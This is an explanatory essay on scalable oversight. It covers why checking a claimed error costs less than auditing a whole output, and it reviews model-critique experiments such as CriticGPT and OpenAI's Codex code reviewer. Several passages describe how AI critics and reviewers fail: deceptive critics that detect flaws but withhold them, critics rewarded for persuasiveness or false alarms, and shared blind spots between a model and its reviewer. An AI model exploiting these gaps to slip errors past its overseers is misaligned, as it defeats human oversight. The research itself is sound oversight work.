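# Why checking one claimed error can be easier than auditing a whole AI output

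## The argument and what it assumes

Suppose an AI system writes a 2,000-line program, and a reviewer receives a claim that line 740 fails on an empty list. She can check the claim without understanding the whole program. She finds the function containing line 740, calls it with an empty list and sees whether it crashes. This takes a few minutes. Finding the same fault without the claim could take her most of a day, and she would still not know whether the other 1,999 lines are sound.

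Several proposals in *scalable oversight* rest on this difference. Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let people supervise AI work they could not reliably evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two influential definitions. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the problem as using limited human oversight effectively, and in 2022 Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The reviewer of the program may lack either the time or the skill. The overseer can also be an AI system, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes less capable systems overseeing more capable ones.

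The problem matters most in training. Developers train many models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kinds of output they rated highly. This feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes. A rater who misses the fault at line 740 gives the program a good mark, and the model learns to write more programs like it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the result as rewarding behaviour that "looks good" without being good. Replacing the raters with a model is cheaper, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that machine labels can be brittle or open to exploitation. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) raised the underlying worry that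 AI progress lets models attempt ever harder tasks without helping people reliably evaluate harder ones. His example was a model that writes an entire codebase, and his remedy was a second model that points out possible bugs for a person to check.

### Producing, auditing and judging

People often confuse three tasks. The first is producing an output, such as a program. The second is a *full audit*, which means examining all of the output, either to find every error or to certify that there are none. The third is judging a *claimed error*, which means deciding whether a particular part of the output is wrong in the way someone claims. A person can be good at judging claimed errors and very bad at the other two tasks. The dispute over whether checking work is easier than doing it is usually about auditing, so evidence about judging single claims does not settle it.

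*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI paper on model-written criticism of summaries, distinguishes three tasks by their inputs and outputs. The producer gets a question and returns an answer. The auditor gets a question and an answer, and has to say whether the answer contains a flaw and what the flaw is. The *judge* gets the question, the answer and a *critique* (a text claiming one or more errors), and returns a yes or a no. The judge starts with the most information and has the least to supply, because the *critic*, the person or model that writes the critique, has already done the searching.

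The paper gives "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs" as an example of an assumption on which assisted evaluation depends, but does not test it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) later found that reviewing the issues a model has reported in a mathematical proof "is easier than identifying issues from scratch". They relied on this in training, and in the last two rounds automated review of reported issues replaced human annotation entirely. Their model was specialised for proofs, however, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares the division of labour between finding and checking errors to the way a human referee first suspects a step and then checks whether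 the suspicion holds.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the argument. It used research-level mathematics problems and a deliberately weak model to imitate a reviewer whose ability falls short of the work. The model judged whole solutions in one condition and single proposed errors in the other. Its AUROC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 is guessing), was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for single errors. Asking the model for more verdicts on whole solutions did not close the gap, because the benefit of extra votes levelled off. This is good evidence for the argument, although the judge was a model and not a person. The two figures also come from different collections of items, so some of the gap may reflect proposed errors that were easy to dismiss.

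### One example against every part

Behind the difference in effort lies a difference in logic. "There is an error in this program" is true if a single part is faulty, so one example proves it. "There is no error in this program" is a claim about every part, and no single part can prove it. (Complexity theory has a formal version of this contrast.)

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J. If one of 200 requirements is broken, the organiser has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. But if a colleague claims that the same speaker is in two rooms at ten o'clock, the organiser can check the claim by comparing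 two entries.

A *witness* is evidence that settles a claimed error by itself, such as a counterexample or a failing test. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this idea to build a method for comparing AI models. A judge with a limited budget examines a witness and returns one of three verdicts: upheld, rejected or unresolved. If the judge never upholds an invalid witness, an upheld claim shows that the answer is wrong. If no critic produces a witness, it follows only that the critics who examined the answer did not prove it wrong.

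A confirmed claim shows that the output contains an error, but whether that justifies rejecting the output depends on the error. A misspelt comment in a program is a real error but no reason to discard the program. Nie and colleagues therefore have their judging model classify each claim as not real, minor or substantial, and they reject a solution only when at least one claim is substantial. What counts as substantial depends on how the output will be used, since a gap that is acceptable in a proof sketch may cause an accident in software that runs a machine.

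### What the judge saves

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) includes in its definition of scalable oversight that the overseer should use substantially fewer resources than the system under evaluation. In a hypothetical example, a program has 100 segments that each take 3 minutes to read carefully, so a full audit takes 300 minutes. If a critic submits four claims that each take 5 minutes to judge, the judge needs 20 minutes, a fifteenth of the time.

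The 20 minutes grow with the number of claims, true or false. At 60 claims the judge spends 300 minutes and the saving is gone. In general the judge saves time only while

(number of claims) × (minutes per claim) < (number of segments) × (minutes per segment).

The comparison overstates the advantage of judging claims in one way and understates it in another. The 300-minute audit produces an opinion on the whole program, while the 20 minutes of judging produce a verdict on only four claims. But many bugs come from two segments that are each fine alone and do not fit together. 100 segments make 4,950 pairs, and an audit that spends three minutes on each segment will not cover them. Judging a claim that names the two segments may still take only 5 minutes.

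### What silence is worth

If the critic reports no fault, that can be evidence that a program is sound, though not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the critic finds faults that are there. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 programs are flawed, and that the judge upholds every real claim and rejects every false one. A critic that finds 80% of the 200 flawed programs catches 160 and misses 40. The 800 sound programs also pass, so 40 of the 840 that pass, or about 4.8%, are flawed.

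A critic that finds only 30% of the flawed programs catches 60 and lets 140 through. Then 940 programs pass, and about 14.9% of them are flawed, not much better than the original 20%. Someone who knows only that no claims against a program were upheld cannot tell which of these critics examined it.

If a share *f* of outputs is flawed, and the critic and judge together detect a share *d* of those, the flawed share among outputs that pass is *f*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *fd*). Suppose 20% of programs are flawed and the critic finds 80% of them. If the judge wrongly dismisses a quarter of those findings, *d* falls to 60% and the flawed share among passing programs rises from about 4.8% to about 9.1%.

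The argument therefore depends heavily on knowing *d*, but for real work nobody has a list of the true errors to measure it against. Leike proposed planting a subtle flaw in a real response, showing evaluators either the original or the flawed version, and counting how often they find the flaw with and without the critic's help. An audience member objected that evaluators might notice that somebody had tampered with the text without understanding what was wrong with it. Leike agreed, and added that a model might be good at guessing what kind of flaw a model would plant. For either reason, a critic could score well on planted errors and worse on natural ones.

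Running the critic again raises *d* only if later attempts catch flaws that earlier ones missed. If the weaker critic's attempts were independent, seven of them would find about 92% of flawed programs, and only 2.0% of the programs that pass would be flawed. If the critic misses the same programs every time, repeating it adds nothing and the figure stays at 14.9%. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) treats the extreme case, in which a whole family of critics cannot detect a certain error, so consulting more of them provides no evidence about it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, describes a plausible way for this to happen, in which the model that proposes a result and the model that checks it both treat the same faulty lemma as true. Shao and colleagues nevertheless marked a proof as correct for training when repeated analyses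 turned up no confirmed issue. They report that quality checks found these automated labels in good agreement with expert judgement, which suggests that *d* was high on their problems but doesn't show what it would be on others.

Where mistakes are expensive, an expert will want to look at whatever passes. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of outputs the expert must then review for each valid one that reaches her:

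1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *TNR*) / (*p*(1 − *FNR*)).

Here *p* is the share of outputs that are valid, *TNR* is the share of invalid outputs that the filter rejects, and *FNR* is the share of valid outputs that it rejects by mistake. When one output in ten is valid and the filter never rejects a valid one, rejecting 40% of the invalid outputs leaves the expert with 6.4 outputs to review for each valid one. Rejecting 70% leaves her with 3.7. An imperfect critic can therefore save a lot of expert time, even when its failure to find an error is far too weak as evidence of validity to replace the expert's review.

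### Four conditions

The argument needs four things to be true:

- somebody can point to the fault;
- some critic can find it and will report it;
- a judge can settle the claim from a small part of the work;
- false alarms, that is, claimed errors that are not errors, are few or cheap to reject.

An error at line 740 is easy to point to, but when a program's whole design suits the wrong problem, there is no single line to point to. Some faults are also hard to put into words. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that must argue for the most likely next word in a document. It may pick the right word using many statistical patterns that it cannot articulate, while a worse word has a neat justification. Saunders and colleagues had already conceded that their approach does not deal with outputs whose problem the model cannot express, and suggested that this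 may be a core difficulty of alignment.

A critic may be unable to see an error, which results in a *miss*, a real error that no critique points out. It may also detect the error and not report it. This is a concern because the outputs being checked may come from deceptive models, and a critic built from the same model as the producer may be deceptive too. *Debate*, in which two models argue against each other before a judge, is partly an attempt to address this by giving each side a reason to expose the other's errors.

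Telling whether a claim is local can be harder than it looks. Marro and colleagues contrast confirming that a 50-page proof is valid with checking whether one step follows from the previous one, which is often manageable. In the empty-list example, though, running the function shows only that it crashes. Whether the crash matters depends on whether the rest of the program can ever pass the function an empty list, and to learn that, the reviewer may have to read every place that calls it. Leike mentioned bugs that only a complicated test case can demonstrate, so the judge needs help judging the test. The problem can be worse outside code. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan for climate change, where checking one part raises economic questions whose answers depend on the effects of climate change.

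Dividing the work into smaller pieces does not always solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Nie and colleagues show the judging model the full problem and solution for a related reason, since a step can look wrong out of context.

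A critic can have a strong incentive to raise false alarms. Shao and colleagues noticed that their first training scheme rewarded a model for giving a flawed proof the right low score, even if the issues it listed were invented, so they added a second model to check that the issues existed. Human judges can also miss false alarms, because a critique can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

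A claimed error is easiest to check when it comes with a witness, such as a counterexample that can be run. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of the programs that mark AI agents' work on benchmark tasks. An AI auditor reads a marking program and reports possible defects. A quick check confirms that the cited line exists and contains the code described, and a second model then tries to refute the finding. If the finding survives, the real marking program is run on the counterexample, and the finding counts only if the counterexample scores as predicted. The audit found defects in 27 of 82 tasks this way. A false alarm wastes only a little computing time. When the claim is that a function is badly designed, there is nothing to run, and the judge may spend as long on a false alarm as on a real fault.

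## Flaws in summaries: the 2022 OpenAI critique experiment

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether people find more flaws in a text when a model suggests possible ones. The texts were short summaries that answered a question about a longer passage, such as what an article says about a man's character. OpenAI's labellers, contractors who write and rate text, had to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others could use eight critiques from a model.

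The passages were stories, Wikipedia articles and news pages of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Labellers had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. For each question, they saw one of three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeller wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Six people worked on each question, one for each combination of summary and help, and none of them had seen the passage before.

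Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to imitate about 15,000 critiques of such summaries, written by labellers from the same pool. The same model also wrote the summaries, so the critic should have been able to detect any flaw that the producer could. In the experiment, the model sorted its critiques by how helpful it estimated each one to be. Labellers could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

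With the critic's help, labellers found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without it. Their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the flaws they listed with its help came directly from the critic.

Most of the critic's claims were about missing content. These are often easy to check, because the labeller only has to find the fact in the passage and see that the short summary leaves it out. Judging whether the omission matters is harder, because every summary leaves something out, so a critic can always name another omission. Minor flaws increased most, with smaller increases in major and critical ones, and Saunders and colleagues admit that some of the flaws on the assisted lists were nit-picks. The rise from 54% to 78% is therefore weak evidence that the labellers understood the summaries better.

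### Why the planted flaws were needed

The lists could also have been longer because labellers accepted persuasive false alarms, and counting accepted claims doesn't distinguish these from real help. The misleading summaries made it possible to check, because the people who wrote them knew what was wrong before any critic or labeller looked, and wrote it down. These writers later checked whether each labeller's list contained the planted flaw and judged whether the other entries were valid.

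Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the model's help. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its own standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the critiques written with help valid, and 73% of those written without it, so the labellers were not just accepting whatever the model suggested.

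Although the share of valid critiques held steady, longer lists contained more false alarms. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the shares above imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39.

One misleading summary of an article about the screenwriter Andrew Birkin included the invented detail that he had moved into a silver bus. The labeller without help wrote only that the summary misconstrued certain details, which is too vague to check. The critic's list included the claim that the text doesn't mention him moving into a silver bus. The labeller who saw that list could check the claim by searching the passage for "bus". She added it to her own list and rated the summary 3 out of 7, while the unassisted labeller rated it 5.

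In another case the help failed. The writer of a summary about the Isle of Man Treasury had removed a closing sentence saying the Treasury had almost 50 responsibilities, so that the few in the summary looked like the full list. Neither labeller noticed, and the one with help accepted a different critique, about the Treasury's customs division, which the critic had scored at 0.04 out of 1 for helpfulness.

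Even with the critic's help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. Suppose that 20% of summaries contain such a flaw and that a reader rejects a summary only when she finds the flaw. By the formula in the previous section, 15.4% of the summaries that pass are flawed if she works alone, and 12.1% if she uses the critic. That is a real improvement, but a summary that passes is still not much safer than an unchecked one.

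### What the help saved

In an earlier trial Saunders and colleagues varied the number of critiques that labellers saw:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws listed per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 |

With eight critiques, the time stayed the same and the number of flaws nearly doubled, so labellers spent an average of 4.8 minutes per listed flaw instead of 8.5. In the main experiment, labellers with help took slightly longer because they had more flaws to write down. Each additional flaw was associated with about one more minute of work. This fits the idea that handling a ready-made claim takes much less time than searching for a flaw, but it is a correlation, not a measurement of how long it takes to judge a claim.

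The task left little room to save more time. OpenAI's announcement of the results, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), acknowledges that summarisation is not difficult for people, who need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

People can also find more flaws without judging the whole summary more accurately. A former member of the OpenAI team made this point in a commentary, also titled *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The commentator thinks the clearest test would be whether critiques help people judge quality faster and more accurately, as measured against the judgements of careful readers of the full text. He or she calls the work promising but "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach will work for alignment in practice.

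Saunders and colleagues had begun with a test of this kind. Labellers compared summaries, and the combined opinion of five unassisted labellers served as the correct answer. Human-written critiques improved the comparisons by a statistically significant amount, while the gains from model-written critiques were small and could have been noise. Since labellers benefited from good critiques, the weak point in 2022 seems to have been the quality of the model's critiques. Labellers also rated those critiques as helpful substantially less often than human ones.

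When two labellers ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries. This counts against the idea that critiques are easier to judge than summaries, although ranking critiques by helpfulness is a different task from deciding whether one claim is true. Still, if it is unclear what a good summary should contain, it will be just as unclear whether a complaint about missing content is fair.

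### Detecting a flaw without naming it

Saunders and colleagues wanted to know how much their models could detect and not put into words, so they compared three abilities on one scale:

- *Generating*: the model writes one summary, and people judge its quality.
- *Discriminating*: the model writes two summaries and gives each a score for how likely it is to contain a flaw. The summary with the better score is kept.
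- *Critiquing*: the model writes two summaries and a critique of each. A person rates how serious each critique is, counting invalid ones as harmless, and the summary with the less serious critique is kept.

Each selection method is compared with a random pick from the same two summaries. A perfect method ties half the time, when the random pick is also the better summary, and wins the other half. If a tie counts as half a win, a perfect method has a win rate of 75% and a coin flip has 50%. With *N* summaries, the maximum win rate is 1 − 1/(2*N*).

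On summaries, choosing by score worked better than choosing by critique. The difference stayed roughly constant across five models of increasing capability, although the larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work. OpenAI concluded that the models can detect some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". If so, a more capable critic will not necessarily report a larger share of the problems it detects to the judge.

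Saunders and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which is that the score might reflect clues other than flaws. For example, a model could recognise a particular labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller's summaries tend to attract criticism. It would then predict criticism correctly without having detected a flaw. Their results do not show how much of the gap comes from such clues and how much from flaws that the model detected but left out of its critiques.

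The gap also depends on the task. The score did better than the critiques in a logic task where the critic had to name the clause that an answer violated. The critiques did better in adding six-digit numbers and answering reading-comprehension questions. One likely reason is that a program checked every critique in these tasks. The model could flag a digit that was only possibly wrong, and the program would discard the claim if the digit was correct. The score had no such correction. In these tasks, a reliable check that takes little compute can make up for a critic that often guesses.

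Training a model only on the score, without critiques, could teach it to repeat human mistakes. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that no human knows about yet. People would label the vulnerable programs as safe, and a model trained on those labels would learn to do the same. But a person might be able to confirm the vulnerability once somebody points it out, so a critic trained to make claims that people can confirm could find it even though it is missing from all the labels.

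On the summaries, however, the direct score worked better than critiques. In a test based on a simple two-step version of debate, Saunders and colleagues gave their largest model pairs of honest and misleading summaries and measured how often it could pick the honest one. In one condition, the model wrote several critiques of each summary, scored them for helpfulness, and picked as honest the summary whose best critique scored lower. Accuracy improved with more critiques but seemed to level off below the accuracy of the direct score.

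The helpfulness score may partly explain this result, because it doesn't measure how serious a flaw is. The model gave 0.73 to a critique that corrected "principals" to "principles" in one sample, and 0.74 in another to a critique that caught a summary saying soldiers had come for a girl's mother when they had come for her father. A spelling mistake in an honest summary can therefore outweigh a false statement in a misleading one. The labels used to train the direct score were also fairly good, and their occasional careless mistakes tend to average out in training. Critiques could have a greater advantage on tasks where people make the same mistake every time. No person judged the critiques in this test, so it measures how well the model ranks its own claims, not how well a human judge can check them.

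The next year, *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on mathematics, code and factual questions. Only the large models of that time distinguished right answers from wrong ones noticeably better than chance, and all of them had particular trouble with their own answers. Critics have improved since, partly through training. The 2022 critic only imitated people, so it was unlikely to write anything a labeller would not have written. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) instead trained its critic with reinforcement learning. This difference matters for the figures of 71% and 73%, because rewarding a critic for convincing people gives it an incentive to be persuasive that imitation does not.

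### Critiques of critiques

If judging a critique is easier than writing one, judging a critique of a critique might be easier still. Saunders and colleagues had already suggested training critics of critics, and they drew a parallel with complexity theory in an appendix. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with 32 Chinese graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, mostly from school, university and civil service examinations.

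At the lowest level, a participant answered a question and explained her choice. At the next, another participant read two such answers, wrote a critique comparing them and chose an answer of his own. In a critique of critiques, a third participant read both answers and two critiques before choosing. Each level takes more labour than the one below, and Wen and colleagues compared the results with majority votes that took about as much effort as one critique of critiques. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

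| Questions | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service test | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Critique of critiques does far better than a single answer, but much of that gain comes from having more people work on the question, since a vote among answers also does far better than one answer. Compared with a vote among critiques, the extra level gains at most 4 points, or two or three questions out of 64, and it gains nothing on Chinese reading. The participants did more than follow the majority, though. In mathematics, they reached 90.6%, while adopting the most common earlier answer would have given 81.3%.

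Wen and colleagues added a third level of critique for English reading and mathematics, and accuracy rose to 67.2% and 93.8% respectively. Participants generally became more confident at higher levels. Time per question fell in Chinese reading, from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 minutes for a critique of critiques, but rose slightly in mathematics, from 14.6 to 15.5 minutes.

In these experiments, a participant at a higher level sees everything from the levels below and has to choose the right answer to the original question, which is a different task from judging whether a single claimed error is real. Wen and colleagues suggest that people may do well here because they find comparing two things easier than evaluating one. The questions also have a short list of possible answers, so a participant who reads two conflicting explanations has already narrowed the choice, while someone reviewing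 a long program or report has no such list.

The participants then judged the work of AI models on harder questions, which the models answered more accurately than the participants did. On difficult mathematics questions, participants alone got 43.8% right and the larger of two models, Qwen2.5-72B, got 63.3%. Participants got 68.8% after reading two of the model's answers, and 70.3% after also reading its critiques of them. So people who could not match the model at answering could still improve on its answers. Adding a further level of critique reduced their accuracy to 65.6%. Across the two models and two subjects, accuracy was lower with this further level than without it in three of four cases, so the results only weakly support the claim that each level is easier than the last.

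Models working without people gained little from the extra levels. Wen and colleagues found that when two small models received one correct and one incorrect answer, Gemma2 9B ended up with the correct one 42.3% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 55.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, Qwen found the right answer in only 1.1% of cases. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those of 2026, so the percentages are out of date, but critics that share an error are still a problem.

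## Code review with model critics

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, to find bugs in Python programs that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, reads a user's request and the program, then quotes lines and comments on what is wrong with them.

One user asked ChatGPT for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir", and CriticGPT objected that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A judge can confirm this in seconds, since "/safedir2/secret.txt" starts with the same characters. CriticGPT also complained that the function opened files only for reading, though the user hadn't asked to write to them. McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT overstated the severity of its other complaints about the function.

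### Training on planted bugs

For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. They then described each bug as if they had caught it in *code review*, where a colleague checks a change before it enters a shared codebase. OpenAI asked them to verify that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule made the bugs noticeably subtler, though OpenAI did not enforce it strictly.

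The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one built from her own description. She rated each on whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed any severe problems, or contained nitpicks or invented problems, and on its overall quality. OpenAI used the overall rankings to train a *reward model*, which predicts human ratings. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

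A contractor who has planted a bug can compare the critic's claim with a fault she already knows about. This avoids much of the difficulty of rating critiques of unaltered programs. Many of those programs have no severe bug, and contractors might not notice a severe bug that every critique missed. They might also struggle to check an obscure claim.

Planted bugs also made the ratings more consistent. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or missed something. When two contractors ranked critiques by overall quality, they often disagreed if the program was an ordinary low-rated one, but agreed significantly more if it had a planted bug and they could read its description. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect inconsistent ratings were the cause.

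CriticGPT attaches its comments to quoted lines, but experienced programmers still disagreed about critiques until somebody told them what the bug was. This complicates the idea that claimed errors are easy to judge. Some of the disagreement was probably about length and style, since the programmers were ranking whole critiques rather than deciding whether one claim was true. Even so, the high agreement on planted bugs shows only that people can match a claim to a known answer, which nobody has for ordinary code.

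McAleese and colleagues report that the critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic's score on planted bugs can therefore overstate its ability to find natural ones, a risk Leike had acknowledged in his talk the year before.

### How the critic compared with human reviewers

McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on natural bugs, using programs that a ChatGPT rater had marked down and in which the rater had identified a clear problem. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them, and preferred CriticGPT's to a human reviewer's in 63% of cases. On planted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time, and the models caught many more of the bugs than human reviewers did. The natural bugs were typically easier for people, since a person had already spotted each one.

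The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per review, although the programs were usually short. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse than the models mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular Python libraries or because the bugs were hard. The 50 minutes give a rough idea of how long a full audit takes, but the experiment did not measure how long a person takes to judge one ready-made comment.

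Another test used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most were not about code. CriticGPT critiqued each one, and whenever it claimed a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When contractors reviewed "flawless" answers again without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

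The two percentages have different denominators. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic claimed a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic claimed a problem in half of the answers, the confirmed problems would come to 12% of all answers, twice the share found in the second look. If it claimed a problem in a quarter of the answers, the share would be 6%, and the critic would have added nothing. The contractors had also read the critique before they decided, so a persuasive false alarm could have counted as a success. In the other 76% of reviews, the claim was wrong, too minor to change the rating much or not convincing enough.

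A smaller experiment directly tested whether critiques help people reach the right verdict. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly, because the critic could not spot the bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task, since they had sampled many solutions to find ones that passed but only one critique of each solution.

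McAleese and colleagues found that asking for a critique can reveal faults that a score misses. They trained a classifier to tell altered programs from originals, then looked at the tenth of cases in which it was most confidently wrong. The critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of those cases. The researchers did not measure whether their critic, like the one for summaries, left out flaws that a direct score detected.

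### Misses against false alarms

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false alarm or a nitpick. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented bugs more often also caught more of the real ones. This is a trade-off between *precision*, the share of claims that are correct, and *recall*, the share of real bugs that the critic catches.

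CriticGPT used a search that lets its operator choose a balance without retraining the model. It works in four rounds:

1. The search makes the critic begin a comment by quoting part of the program, and samples four ways to continue.
2. The reward model scores the resulting critiques, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search makes the critic add another quoted passage and comment to each of the two, again in four versions, and repeats the scoring.
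4. After the last round there are 28 candidates, four from the first round and eight from each of the other three. The search picks the one with the highest value of

(reward model's score) + *λ* × (number of quoted passages).

The search adds *λ* times the number of quoted passages to each critique's score, so a higher *λ* favours longer critiques. Suppose a critique with two quoted passages scores 2.0 and one with five scores 1.4. If *λ* is 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, and the search picks the short critique. If *λ* is 0.3, the totals are 2.6 and 2.9, and it picks the long one. The standard version of CriticGPT quoted four passages on average. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance is best for training, because it was too expensive to collect feedback and train a separate model for each setting.

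Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT wrote critiques that were about as complete as the model's own, with fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. The contractor started from a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often reworded them or added their own. Deleting a false alarm requires only judging a claim, so this is the paper's best evidence that people can judge claims about bugs they would not have found. However, contractors left some false alarms in, and the teams' critiques contained more of them than critiques by contractors working alone.

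The team's critiques were also no more preferred overall than CriticGPT's alone. Contractors chose the team's critiques over unassisted human ones in 60% of comparisons and CriticGPT's in 63%, a difference small enough to be noise.

All of this concerns short programs in a single file. McAleese and colleagues warn that real bugs can be spread across many lines and "may not be simple to localize or explain", and they did not investigate such bugs. Suppose a line in one file records a delay in seconds and a line in another file reads it as milliseconds. Neither line is wrong by itself, so a comment on either line alone would give the judge only half of the evidence.

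### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

In December 2025, OpenAI described a successor to CriticGPT that reviews real codebases. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use. The new reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding model, and checks *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Earlier tools mostly had access only to the changed lines. A GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole codebase and could run code, and special training improved it further.

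Trębacz and colleagues decided to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that bothers them with bad comments. They want each comment to have a high value of

*P*(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − *P*(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that missing a real bug would waste 120 minutes later, and that a false alarm wastes 20 minutes beyond the time spent checking it, perhaps on a needless change. If a comment takes 10 minutes to check, it is worth posting when the chance that it is correct exceeds about 21%. If it takes an hour, the chance must exceed about 57%. When comments are harder to check, the reviewer therefore has to leave out more of them, including some that are correct.

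Some review comments take an hour to check. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled several comments on her code that she first thought were wrong. It took her an hour of digging to discover that Codex was right. OpenAI also hired very experienced software engineers to evaluate the reviewer, and they found it very hard to tell whether comments on other people's code were correct. This suggests that the person who wrote a program is often a better judge of a claimed error than an outside expert, because that person already knows what the code should do. If a model wrote the program, there may be no person with that knowledge.

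During training, by contrast, Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive automated check to grade a model's code, since no developer has to read its false alarms. The check can also use extra information about the task, while the deployed reviewer has to guess what the developer intended.

The usage figures come from OpenAI and date from late 2025. The reviewer checked every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 a day outside it. When it commented on a pull request inside OpenAI, the author changed the code in 52.7% of cases. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written alone, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of developers' reactions to comments were positive.

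A code change is better evidence than a positive reaction, but it doesn't prove that the comment was right. An author may follow a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing, particularly when Codex makes the edit. None of the figures count bugs that the reviewer missed. This omission matters because the same model writes and reviews the code, and it may have the same blind spots in both roles. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer raises useful issues in Codex's code and in human code, and conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective. But the comparison leaves out any bug that Codex can neither avoid nor recognise, because the reviewer doesn't comment on it.

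They also limited how much computation the reviewer could use, and varied the limit. With a small fraction of what the generator had used, the reviewer still caught a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. Its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code as they lowered this limit. The test contained only known bugs, many of which may have been easy to find, so it gives little information about bugs that earlier reviews missed.

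A reviewer that reports few problems can also give false confidence. Trębacz said that people at OpenAI had begun to rely on the reviewer's approval as verification. Because its designers chose to tolerate more misses, a review with no reported problems is weaker evidence that the code is sound than it would be from a reviewer that reports every suspicion.

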